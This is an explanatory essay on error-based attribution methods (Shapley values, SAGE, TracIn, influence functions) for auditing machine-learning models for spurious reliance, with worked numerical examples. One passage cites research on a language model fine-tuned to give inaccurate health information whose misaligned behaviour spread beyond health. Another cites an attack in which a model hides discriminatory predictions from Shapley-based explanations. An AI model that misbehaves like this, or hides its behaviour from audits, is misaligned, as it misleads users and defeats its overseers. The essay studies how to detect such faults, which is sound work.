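# Attributing a Model's Errors Instead of Its Outputs to Find Spurious Reliance

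## What it means to attribute an error

Attribution methods take a number that a machine-learning model produces and divide it among the things that contributed to it. Engineers use them to learn why a model behaves as it does, and often to check whether it reaches its answers for a bad reason. Most of these methods divide the model's output, such as a predicted price, the probability of a disease, or the score of a class. A smaller group divides the model's error, the distance between the output and a correct answer. The arithmetic is often identical, but the scores mean different things.

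In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the network relies on a tag that marks the hospital. For their experiments, they built such networks on purpose. In one case, they added a tag to the hand X-rays of all children before puberty, so that a network for estimating bone age could recognise that group from the tag alone. A common check is a heat map, which colours each pixel by its contribution to the output. If the engineer suspects the tag and picks an X-ray that carries it, the map can show her that the tag matters. It cannot show her whether the tag made this prediction more or less accurate, because it is computed without the correct answer. It also does not identify the training images from which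 the network learned to use the tag. She needs a correct answer for each X-ray to learn whether the tag helps, and a method that divides a number among training images instead of pixels to find the images responsible.

### Output, loss and audit set

A simplified version of the hand X-ray network returns the probability that a child has not yet reached puberty. For the X-ray of a fifteen-year-old well past puberty, it outputs 0.60. The loss is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer, which here is 0. Squared error, the usual loss for predicting quantities, gives (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right class. The network assigned "past puberty" a probability of 0.40, so its cross-entropy is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. Computing either loss requires knowing the child's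 true stage of development.

Spurious reliance, also called a shortcut, is dependence on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to the task. For example, a hospital tag contains no information about a child's bones. But the data doesn't show that the tag is an illegitimate cue, and Adebayo and colleagues point out that an expert in the field must make that judgement.

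Misgeneralization is the broader failure, in which a model's behaviour fits the training data but goes wrong in new conditions because the model learned an unintended rule. A network that relies on a tag misgeneralizes when it is used at a hospital that tags its films differently. Other cases involve no visible cue. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a language model that developers had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. Its bad behaviour spread well beyond health, and the prompt contained no tag that a heat map could highlight.

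Attributing a model's loss requires a set of examples with trusted answers, called the audit set. Which examples it contains matters as much as the choice of method. Suppose every X-ray in the audit set comes from the hospital that tags its younger patients. The tag predicts the right answer there too, so relying on it lowers the loss, and an error attribution will correctly credit the tag as a useful feature on those X-rays. The attribution can expose the reliance as a fault only if the audit set also includes X-rays on which the tag and the child's age disagree.

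### The Shapley value

Many attribution methods borrow their rule for dividing a number from cooperative game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce it with a company whose profit, $v(S)$, depends on the set $S$ of employees who come to work that day. How much of the profit does each employee deserve? The Shapley value compares the profit with and without employee $i$, for every possible group of colleagues, and takes a weighted average of the differences:

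$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all players and $|D|$ is their number. The weights look arbitrary, but they follow from an equivalent procedure that Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also give. Put the players in a random order, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change that follows its arrival. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. Within any one order the changes add up to the whole distance from the empty group to the full one, so the averages do as well:

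$$\sum_{i\in D}\phi_i(v)=v(D)-v(\varnothing)$$

This is the efficiency property. The shares account for the entire payoff, with nothing left over.

In the hand X-ray example, the two players are the bones and the tag. Suppose the network returns 0.20 with neither, 0.10 with the bones alone, 0.80 with the tag alone and 0.60 with both. The tag raises the output by 0.60 if it is added first and by 0.50 if it is added after the bones, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The bones lower the output by 0.10 if added first and by 0.20 if added after the tag, so their value is −0.15. The two values add up to 0.40, the total change in output from 0.20 with neither to 0.60 with both.

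When the payoff is the reduction in squared error, the four losses for the fifteen-year-old, whose correct answer is 0, are 0.04, 0.01, 0.64 and 0.36. The tag raises the loss by 0.60 if it is added first and by 0.35 if it is added second, so its share of the reduction is −0.475. If a younger child's X-ray produced the same four outputs, the correct answer would be 1 and the tag's share would be positive.

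| | Share of the output, either child | Share of the loss reduction, child past puberty | Share of the loss reduction, child before puberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | +0.55 | −0.475 | +0.625 |
| Bones | −0.15 | +0.155 | −0.145 |
| Sum | +0.40 | −0.32 | +0.48 |

Both children have the same output attribution, but the sign of the error attribution depends on the label. Loss attributions also differ by label on real data. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) computes attributions for both the output and the loss of one classifier, which predicts mortality from health-survey data. It plots the loss attributions for positive and negative labels separately because they differ so much.

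Attributing the loss adds little when there is one X-ray and two classes, because anyone who knows the correct label can see from the output attribution that the tag pushed the prediction toward the wrong class. It is more useful when an auditor has thousands of examples and wants one figure per feature, because the loss attributions already account for each example's label and can be summed directly.

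The example also skips the hard step of deciding what a network should return when it "has" no tag. The network takes a full image as input, so the analyst has to fill the gap, perhaps with a blank patch or with patches from other X-rays. Sundararajan and Najmi show that such choices lead to very different Shapley values for the same prediction, and that some of them give credit to features the model never uses. Using the loss as the payoff does not remove the problem. There are also $2^d$ groups to evaluate with $d$ players, so in practice most methods estimate the values by sampling or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

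### Three things to divide a number among

The players can be training examples or internal components, such as neurons and attention heads, as well as input features. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort attribution methods by which of these three they divide a number among. They argue that researchers in the three areas, who rarely read one another's work, use much the same techniques: removing things, taking gradients and fitting linear approximations. Their scheme treats all three kinds of method as ways to divide the model's output. But several of the training-data methods they describe use the gradient of the loss on a test example, so the scheme should also sort methods by the quantity they divide, such as the output or the loss.

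SHAP uses Shapley values to attribute a single prediction to input features. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE, which uses Shapley values to attribute the reduction in average loss over a dataset to those features.

To attribute an output to training examples, *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) writes a classifier's raw score for a test image as a sum with one term per training image. Each term multiplies a weight by the similarity between the two images in the network's last hidden layer. A positive term raises the score of a class and a negative one lowers it. TracIn instead attributes the loss on a test example, by comparing the direction in which a training example moved the network's parameters with the direction that would lower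 that loss. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight, can be applied to either the score or the loss.

Researchers can also attribute either a model's outputs or its errors to its components. In causal mediation analysis, a researcher disturbs one component and measures how the output changes. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) treats the network's filters as players in a cooperative game and accepts any measure of performance as the payoff, including loss, accuracy or the disparity between demographic groups.

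| What receives a share | Target: output | Target: loss |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | SHAP | SAGE |
| Training examples | Representer points | TracIn |
| Internal components | Causal mediation analysis | Neuron Shapley |

The names that researchers give their targets are a poor guide to the right column. A more reliable test is whether a trusted answer enters the calculation. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, make the distinction exact for input features. Write $F(x_S)$ for the model's prediction when it has only the features in $S$, $y$ for the correct answer and $\ell$ for the loss function. The payoff can then be any of these:

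$$u(S)=F(x_S),\qquad v(S)=-\ell\bigl(F(x_S),\,y\bigr),\qquad w(S)=-\ell\bigl(F(x_S),\,F(x)\bigr)$$

Dividing $u$ is output attribution, and dividing $v$ is error attribution. Dividing the payoff $w$ is also output attribution, even though $w$ contains a loss function, because it compares the model's partial prediction with its own full prediction. A network that is confidently wrong because of a tag can therefore score perfectly on $w$ with the tag alone.

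*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) presents COAR, a method that estimates how disabling parts of a network would change a "model output". For classifiers, that output is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. Computing this margin requires the label, so it is much closer to a loss than the name "model output" suggests.

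Dupre la Tour and Mossing attribute a language model's cross-entropy loss to directions inside the network, but they measure the loss on text that the model itself wrote. A low loss therefore means that the text was likely, which is no evidence that it was good. They introduce the judgement of right and wrong when they subtract the scores for an acceptable completion from the scores for a misaligned completion of the same prompt.

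### What counts as an error for a reward model

A reward model needs its own account of error. Developers train it on human preferences to score responses, and its scores then train another model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, describe the usual design: a language model with an extra layer that returns one number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The training data contain no correct scores. Each record holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that a person preferred. The loss therefore has to work on pairs, and the standard choice comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

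$$\ell=-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the preferred response and $y^{-}$ is the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between their scores into a probability that a person would prefer $y^{+}$. If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the loss, because the gap stays the same.

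A score cannot be wrong on its own. Output attribution might show that a response's length added 0.8 to its score, but whether that was a mistake depends on the competing response and on which of the two should have scored higher.

What counts as an error also depends on who labelled the data. Some labellers prefer long answers because they are long, and a reward model that copies this habit will have a low loss on those labellers' data. The error becomes visible only when the model is compared against preferences that someone has better reason to trust. Min and colleagues therefore build their audit sets around the bias they want to find. To look for a bias towards length, they use pairs in which the preferred answer is both helpful and short, so that training examples that reward mere length tend to raise the loss on those pairs. This requires somebody to suspect a length bias before building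 the set.

Attributing a model's loss to its inputs may reveal faults that other checks miss. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated hospital deployment in which the labels of two operating rooms were swapped in the input to a model that predicts how long procedures take. The swap was not visible in the model's total loss, but the share attributed to one of the rooms changed abruptly. The correct answers here became available as each procedure ended, and the swap made predictions worse on the data being audited. A shortcut is harder to catch because it often improves predictions on the available data, and trusted answers from elsewhere may be scarce. Does attributing the loss instead of the output make an audit for spurious reliance more informative, and under what conditions?

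## What theory says: when the loss tells more than the output

The hand X-rays suggested that attributing the loss adds little for one example and more for many. The chain rule explains why.

### One example gives the same ranking

Take a model that returns a single number $f$, and write $\ell(f,y)$ for its loss against the correct answer $y$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j}=\ell'(f,y)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},\qquad \nabla_\theta\,\ell=\ell'(f,y)\,\nabla_\theta f$$

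Here $x_j$ is an input feature, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, which is a single number for each example. For the X-ray of the fifteen-year-old, with an output of 0.60 and a correct answer of 0, squared error has a slope of 2 × (0.60 − 0) = 1.2. Every pixel's gradient score for the loss is therefore 1.2 times its score for the output. For the younger child, whose correct answer is 1, the factor is −0.8. The ranking of the pixels therefore stays the same for the fifteen-year-old and reverses for the younger child.

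The right-hand equation does the same for training examples. An influence function applies the same linear operation to the gradient of any query with respect to the parameters, so each training example's influence on the loss is its influence on the output multiplied by the slope $\ell'$. TracIn adds up scores from several checkpoints, and the slope changes as the model learns, so the proportionality is exact at each checkpoint but only approximate for the sum. If the model's answer is exactly right under squared error, the slope is zero and so are all the loss scores, even if the model relied heavily on a hospital tag.

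A classifier with several classes has one raw score, or logit, $z_k$ per class, which it converts into probabilities $p_k$. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum over the logits:

$$\nabla \ell=\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla z_k$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of the logits' gradients, each weighted by $p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and the label $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a network gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct. The weights are then 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. A cue that raises the first two logits equally will look important if we attribute the predicted class's logit, but it hardly changes the loss, because 0.7 and −0.8 nearly cancel. Attributing the loss can therefore rank cues differently from attributing the predicted class. Attributing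 the probability $p$ of the correct class always gives the loss ranking in reverse, because the gradient of $-\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $-p$. An auditor who knows the label can attribute that output instead of the loss.

Shapley values compare the model with and without a feature instead of taking gradients, so the proportionality can break. It broke for the tag and the bones, whose output shares were 0.55 and −0.15 and whose loss shares were −0.475 and 0.155. There is one case in which it holds exactly. If the model simply adds a contribution $a_i$ from each feature to a baseline prediction $\mu$, and the loss is squared error, then

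$$\phi_i^{\text{loss}}=a_i\,\bigl[(y-\mu)+(y-f)\bigr]$$

The output share of feature $i$ is $a_i$. The bracket is the same for every feature and is the sum of the baseline's error and the full model's error. The formula follows because a group $S$ of features with total contribution $A_S$ reduces the loss by $2(y-\mu)A_S-A_S^2$, and the Shapley value splits each product $2a_ia_j$ in the squared term evenly between features $i$ and $j$.

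### Many examples do not

When the auditor sums loss attributions over an audit set, each example has its own multiplier. The multiplier is large when the model gets the example badly wrong, and its sign depends on the label. Output attributions have no such multiplier. Their signed average often cancels out, so analysts usually average absolute values, which discards the sign.

Two cues are enough to see the difference. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, equally often. Cue $c$ and cue $s$ are also +1 or −1, and are independent of each other once the label is known. Cue $c$ is the legitimate one and agrees with the label 80% of the time everywhere. Cue $s$ is the shortcut, and agrees 90% of the time in the training data. The model is

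$$f=0.3c+0.7s$$

These weights are close to those of the best linear fit to that training data, 0.28 and 0.67, so a reasonable training method would produce a similar model. Removing a cue means setting it to its mean, 0.

With neither cue, the model returns 0 and the average squared error is 1. On data where $s$ agrees 90% of the time, using $c$ alone reduces the loss by 0.270, using $s$ alone reduces it by 0.630, and using both reduces it by 0.698. Cue $c$ therefore contributes 0.270 if added first and 0.068 if added after $s$, for an average of 0.169. Cue $s$ contributes 0.630 if added first and 0.428 if added after $c$, for an average of 0.529. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

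| Agreement of $s$ with the label | Mean absolute output share, $c$ and $s$ | Loss share of $c$ | Loss share of $s$ | Loss with both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.169 | 0.529 | 0.302 |
| 50% | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.270 | −0.490 | 1.220 |
| 10% | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.371 | −1.509 | 2.138 |

A positive loss share means that the cue lowers the loss. The output shares stay the same because the model doesn't change. The shortcut has a positive loss share on data where it works, so the loss shares reveal the problem only on data where it fails. An auditor who has only data like the training data would conclude from the top row that $s$ is the model's best feature, which is true on that data.

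The loss share of $c$ more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, although $c$ is equally reliable throughout. Its share is larger when there are errors from $s$ for it to correct, so a feature's loss share also depends on the other features.

The loss share of $s$ also crosses zero when the shortcut agrees with the label about 69% of the time, because its help and harm then cancel out. An auditor who looked only at loss shares would miss this cue, even though it carries more than twice the weight of the other. The output share is the better guide to whether the model uses a cue at all, while the loss share indicates whether using it helps on a particular set of examples.

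Most of the information about direction comes from having labels rather than from the loss itself. An auditor could get it by multiplying each output share by the label before averaging, which gives the shortcut 0.56, 0 and −0.56 in the three rows. The loss adds information in the middle row, where the shortcut agrees with the label half the time. Its pushes towards and away from the right answer cancel, but the noise it injects increases the squared error by 0.49.

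### A good model has no bad features on familiar data

Covert and colleagues prove a general version of the top row. Suppose the model is optimal, so that its probabilities are the true frequencies of each label given the input, and suppose the loss is cross-entropy. Then the SAGE score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i} w_S\; I(Y;X_i\mid X_S)$$

Here $S$ runs over all groups of other features, and $w_S$ is the Shapley weight of each group. The term $I(Y;X_i\mid X_S)$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning feature $i$ reduces uncertainty about the label when the features in $S$ are already known. The score is a weighted average of these amounts, so it cannot be negative because none of them can be. With squared error, variance replaces uncertainty, and the score still cannot be negative.

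An ordinary evaluation, in which a developer tests a well-trained model on a random part of the collected data, comes close to this case. The size of the hospital tag's score then measures how informative the tag is about the label in that data. A large score can raise the suspicion of an expert who knows that tags have nothing to do with bones, but the score's sign does not indicate a problem.

At the minimum of the training loss, the loss gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. An influence function starts from the summed gradient over the audit set, so if the audit set is the training set, every training example's score is zero. A fresh sample from the same source leaves a small gradient that reflects overfitting and chance. To get a strong signal about a shortcut, the auditor needs examples on which the model is wrong in a consistent direction.

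### What it means to remove a feature

The mutual-information result depends on how the analyst averages the model's output over the possible values of a missing feature, which the two-cue example left unstated. Marginal removal draws those values from the whole dataset, ignoring the features that are still present, while conditional removal draws them only from cases that match those features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two rules agree only when the features are independent of one another. A shortcut is usually correlated with the legitimate features, since both predict the label, so the two rules will usually disagree.

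Conditional removal can credit a feature that the model never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give an example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Two binary features are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and the model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above its average. Marginal removal gives the whole 0.5 to $x_1$. Conditional removal gives 0.25 to each feature, because $x_2$ determines $x_1$.

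Switching to the loss changes nothing here. If the correct answer is $x_1$, the model's squared error is 0.25 lower than that of a constant guess. Marginal removal credits all of the reduction to $x_1$, while conditional removal credits 0.125 to each feature. Suppose $x_1$ is the state of the bones and $x_2$ is the hospital tag. Conditional removal then raises a false alarm about a network that never uses the tag. If the network uses only the tag, conditional removal gives half the credit to the bones, which falsely reassures the auditor.

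The problem also occurs in ordinary data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features, and fitting set seven of the coefficients to zero. Conditional removal still gave those seven features nonzero attributions. It was also fragile, because a tiny amount of added noise is enough to make every value in the data unique. No other case then matches the one under study, so all ten features receive identical shares.

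Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal removal on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the relation between the things they measure. Finding the effect of one input therefore means setting it by hand and leaving the distribution of the others unchanged, as marginal removal does. Covert and colleagues prefer conditional removal in their definition of SAGE because it keeps the reduced model as close as possible to the full one, yields the link to mutual information, and avoids evaluating the model on impossible inputs. They acknowledge that it can credit features the model doesn't use, and suggest that this is sometimes desirable. Their practical algorithm nevertheless uses marginal removal because conditional distributions are hard to estimate.

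*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice a catch-22. Marginal removal runs the model on combinations of feature values that were absent from its training data. If one feature is the product of two others, almost any replacement value for it will be inconsistent with them. The model's outputs on such inputs affect the explanation although they have little to do with real cases. The paper cites an attack that exploits this weakness with a model that makes discriminatory predictions for real applicants but not for the artificial combinations. Labels don't prevent such an attack, because they constrain a model only on real cases. The shares in a loss attribution would still add up to the model's true reduction in loss, but the attacker could move credit or blame from one feature to another.

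Defenders of Shapley-based attribution replied that there is no single right rule. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues, who include two of the developers of SHAP and SAGE, tested the marginal and conditional rules on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default, and the researchers set each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values. This lowered the predicted risk far more with marginal rankings than with conditional ones, because the top marginal features were ones the model used. In the second, the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients. Conditional rankings recovered more of the 40, because they spread credit over correlated genes that the fitted model had dropped.

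An audit for spurious reliance resembles the loan task because it concerns one particular model, so marginal removal is the natural default. But Chen and colleagues also describe a use for conditional removal, which can credit a feature the model was never given. They trained a linear model of mortality without body mass index, and conditional removal still credited body mass index because it was correlated with the remaining features. This apparent false alarm might be useful to an auditor who worries that a model has reconstructed a forbidden feature from others.

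The choice of removal method can matter as much as the choice between output and loss. With conditional removal, the loss shares in the top row of the two-cue example become 0.210 for $c$ and 0.489 for $s$. The middle row does not change, because the shortcut there is random and independent of $c$. In the bottom row, where the shortcut is usually wrong, the share of $c$ falls from 0.371 to 0.008. Conditional removal uses $c$ to infer the likely value of the misleading shortcut, so $c$ is assigned some of the loss that the shortcut causes.

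Under marginal removal, even an optimal model can have negative scores. Suppose a device has two sensors, one reading $y+n$, where $n$ is electrical noise, and the other reading $n+y/2$. The quantity $y$ and the noise are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model $f=2x_1-2x_2$ recovers $y$ perfectly. Its loss shares under marginal removal are 2 for the first sensor and −1 for the second, which makes the second look harmful, yet replacing that sensor's reading with its mean would raise the loss from 0 to 5. The negative share comes from the ordering in which the second sensor is added first, because the model then subtracts noise that the first sensor has not yet contributed. An auditor who finds a negative score should therefore also remove that one feature from the full model and check whether the loss falls. Removing the shortcut in the middle row of the table lowers the loss from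 1.22 to 0.73.

A second sensor that read only the noise would be a suppressor variable, one that has no association with the target but helps a model remove noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many attribution methods that give such variables importance. One is permutation importance, which measures how much performance, usually based on the loss, drops when one feature's values are shuffled across examples. Shuffling the noise sensor raises the squared error from 0 to 2. An audit of reliance would be right to flag the sensor, because the model depends on it, but the result would mislead someone who takes importance as evidence that the feature predicts the label.

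### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can infer a model's behavior from its attributions. They consider methods that are complete (another name for the efficiency property) and linear, meaning that the shares for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of each model's shares. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. For moderately rich classes of models, a user of any such method can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether the output would rise or fall if a feature changed a little. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this result to identifying spurious features.

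A model with one feature shows how this can happen. Completeness requires the feature's share to equal $f(x)$ minus the average output, so the share depends on the model's behaviour far from $x$ and carries no information about the slope nearby. Kumar and colleagues use the model $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, with $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its average output is 0, so at $x=1$ the feature's share is 2. Someone who wants a higher output might take the positive share as a reason to increase $x$, but any change to $x$ lowers the output. The model $f(x)=2x$ also gives a share of 2 at $x=1$, but increasing $x$ raises its output.

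Knowing the correct answer does not help distinguish the two models. Suppose it is 3. At $x=1$ both models return 2, with a squared error of 1, while the average output of 0 has a squared error of 9, so the loss share is 8 for both. Yet if $x$ increases slightly, the loss goes up for the first model and down for the second. The general theorems apply most directly to methods that treat the loss, for a fixed label, as a function of the input and apply SHAP to it. Such a method is complete and linear in that function, and if the networks are flexible enough to produce a rich class of outputs, their losses form a rich class too. The theorems do not strictly cover SAGE, because it averages the predictions before it takes the loss, but the example with two models applies to it unchanged.

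These worst-case results show that a class of models contains pairs that attribution cannot tell apart, but not how often trained networks fall into such pairs. They also concern using a cue's share of the attribution to infer something else. If an auditor wants to know how much accuracy a model gains from the tag on a given set of X-rays, a loss attribution is at least an average of quantities of that kind. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely, then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task. For a suspected tag, that means erasing or swapping the tag and recording the loss each time, with attribution used mainly to decide which cues to test.

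In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stay the same across training runs and order every pair of features all at once. Equally good models can use correlated features in opposite proportions, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must reverse from one model to another. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings. They propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties.

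The argument doesn't depend on whether the ranking comes from outputs or losses. But for an audit, the instability is partly informative. If one training run produces a network that relies on the tag and another produces one that relies on the bones, the auditor needs to know which one the hospital is about to use, and an average over 25 networks would obscure that. The two networks perform equally well when the tag and the bones agree, but their losses differ on X-rays where the tag and the bones disagree.

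### Objections to Shapley values as measures of importance

Kumar and colleagues also object to how conditional removal treats redundant features. If a dataset records the same information twice, the copies get equal shares, but their combined share differs from what a single copy would have received, and the shares of unrelated features change too. The derivation uses only the payoffs of the groups, so it applies to the loss without change. If the dataset in the top row of the two-cue example records the shortcut twice, the shortcut's combined conditional share rises from 0.489 to 0.539 and the legitimate cue's share falls from 0.210 to 0.160, even though the model's predictions stay the same.

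Another complaint, which holds under either removal rule, is about models that multiply their features. Suppose the output $f(x)$ is the product of $d$ independent features, each with mean 0. The average output is 0 if any feature is missing, so only the last feature added changes it. Each feature is last equally often, so each gets $f(x)/d$, even if one value is a hundred times larger than the rest. The shares are also equal when the payoff is the loss, because the error stays at its baseline until the last feature is added. A shortcut that works by switching another feature on or off would be hard to single out by either method.

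At least one known failure of output attribution disappears when the loss is attributed instead. *Explainability is Not a Game* describes a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. Honours students always get a prediction of 1. Of the others, arts students get 7 if they come from an urban household and 4 if they do not, and everyone else gets 0. For an urban honours student in the sciences, honours status alone determines the prediction. But if all combinations are equally likely, its Shapley value for the output is exactly 0, while the field of study gets −0.5 and the household gets about 0.08. Learning the student's honours status raises the expected prediction in some orders of revealing the features and lowers it in others, and the changes cancel.

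If 1 is also the correct answer, the shares of the reduction in squared error are 0.257 for honours status, −0.090 for the household and 0.007 for the field of study. The deciding feature now ranks first by a wide margin. Learning it always reduces the error to zero, whether the expected prediction had been too high or too low, so its contributions do not cancel out. The irrelevant features still receive small shares. This improvement also depends on the prediction being correct, whereas audits often concentrate on wrong predictions.

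The remaining objections concern how people interpret explanations. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists misunderstood SHAP output and trusted it too much, and fieldwork in which managers accepted a model because its important features matched their business intuition. They also cite a user test that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. This finding matters less for error attribution, which starts from known answers. People may still accept a convenient story, although a loss share can contradict it by showing that a plausible feature makes predictions worse. The reply by Chen and colleagues addresses the choice of removal rule but not these problems of interpretation.

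### The log-loss of a model's own text

All of this assumes that $y$ is a trusted answer. Language models make it easy to drop the assumption without noticing, because software computes the cross-entropy of any text in the same way, whoever wrote it. Write $p$ for the model's probabilities and $q$ for the true frequencies of the answers to a question. The expected log-loss depends on where the answer comes from:

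$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\log p(y)]=H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log p(y)]=H(p)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only if they match. Covert and colleagues use the left-hand equation to show that the best classifier is the one that reproduces the true frequencies. The right-hand equation uses the model's own answers instead of the true ones, so the divergence term disappears and only the model's uncertainty remains. A model can therefore score very well with predictions that are confident but wrong.

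Suppose a fine-tuned model recommends a dangerous dose with probability 0.9 and the correct dose with probability 0.1. Its log-loss is 0.11 on the dangerous answer and 2.30 on the correct one. Attributing the 0.11 loss identifies what made the dangerous answer probable. That can be very useful, but it is an output attribution written as a loss, with the sign reversed. The calculation would look the same if the model had recommended the correct dose with probability 0.9.

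Summing over many examples gave the loss its advantage, but here it makes things worse. The gradient of the cross-entropy weights each logit by $p_k-y_k$. If the answers are random samples from the model, $y_k$ equals 1 with probability $p_k$, and the weights average to zero. Gradient scores for the log-loss of unselected samples therefore cancel as the sample grows. They stop cancelling once somebody selects the samples, for example by keeping only the dangerous recommendations, but that selection depends on a judgement of right and wrong. Dupre la Tour and Mossing introduce this judgement by comparing a misaligned completion with an acceptable one for the same prompt. In the dosage example, the comparison is the difference between the two log-losses, and its sign depends on which dose a pharmacist has marked as safe.

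## Dividing the loss among input features

An auditor who has trusted answers can divide a model's loss among its input features in several ways. The methods differ mainly in how many of the $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features they use. The simplest use about $d$ subsets, while Shapley values depend on all of them.

### Removing one feature at a time

Permutation importance needs only the trained model and a table of examples with correct answers. A feature's score is the rise in average loss when the auditor shuffles its values:

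$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(X_i',X_{-i}),Y\bigr)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(X),Y\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $X_i'$ is the shuffled value and $X_{-i}$ stands for all the other features. A negative score means the model does better with the feature shuffled.

This method can miss a shortcut completely. If a cue is already random with respect to the label in the audit set, shuffling it does not change the loss. In the two-cue example, the shortcut scores 0.918 where it agrees with the label 90% of the time and −0.918 where it agrees 10% of the time. At 50% it scores 0, even though it adds 0.49 to the loss.

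Leave-one-feature-out retraining trains a new model without the feature and compares the two losses. As Covert and colleagues point out, two perfectly correlated features will both look unimportant, because the new model can use whichever one remains. This is a serious weakness in an audit, because the score measures whether a feature is needed rather than whether this particular network uses it. If a network relies entirely on a hospital tag but the bones would have worked equally well, retraining without the tag does not raise the loss, so the tag scores zero. The opposite approach, which trains a separate model on each feature alone, undervalues features that are informative only in combination.

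### Dividing the loss of a single example

Shapley values avoid these problems by averaging over subsets of every size, and they can be computed for one example at a time. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeExplainer algorithm calculates them exactly for models built from decision trees, and it can divide either the prediction or the loss. An auditor can then plot the loss shares for every example against time or the value of a feature.

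The hospital study mentioned earlier, in which a model predicted how long procedures would take, did both. Its data covered 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals between June 2012 and May 2016, with 2,185 features for each procedure. Lundberg and colleagues trained the model on the first year of data and ran it on the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The feature for one of the rooms then began to raise the loss instead of lowering it. The change was not visible in the overall loss because these rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures.

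The plots also revealed two problems that the researchers had not planted. Soon after the deployment began, the loss attributed to general anaesthesia spiked. The researchers went back to the hospital and found that a broken link in the record system had left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures. The other problem developed slowly, in a feature marking procedures to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The feature lowered the loss at first but was raising it by the end. New catheters and specialised staff had made these procedures much shorter, so the model was overestimating their length. The difference between early and late procedures was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹).

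Lundberg and colleagues compared these plots with the overall loss, which is what most companies monitor. They also argued that statistics on the inputs would miss a swap between two rooms used equally often. They did not compare the plots with output attributions. For the atrial fibrillation feature, the output share would have stayed much the same while the predictions based on it went out of date, because the model was fixed and the change was in how long the procedures took. The blank anaesthesia field did change the inputs, so an output attribution might have caught it too.

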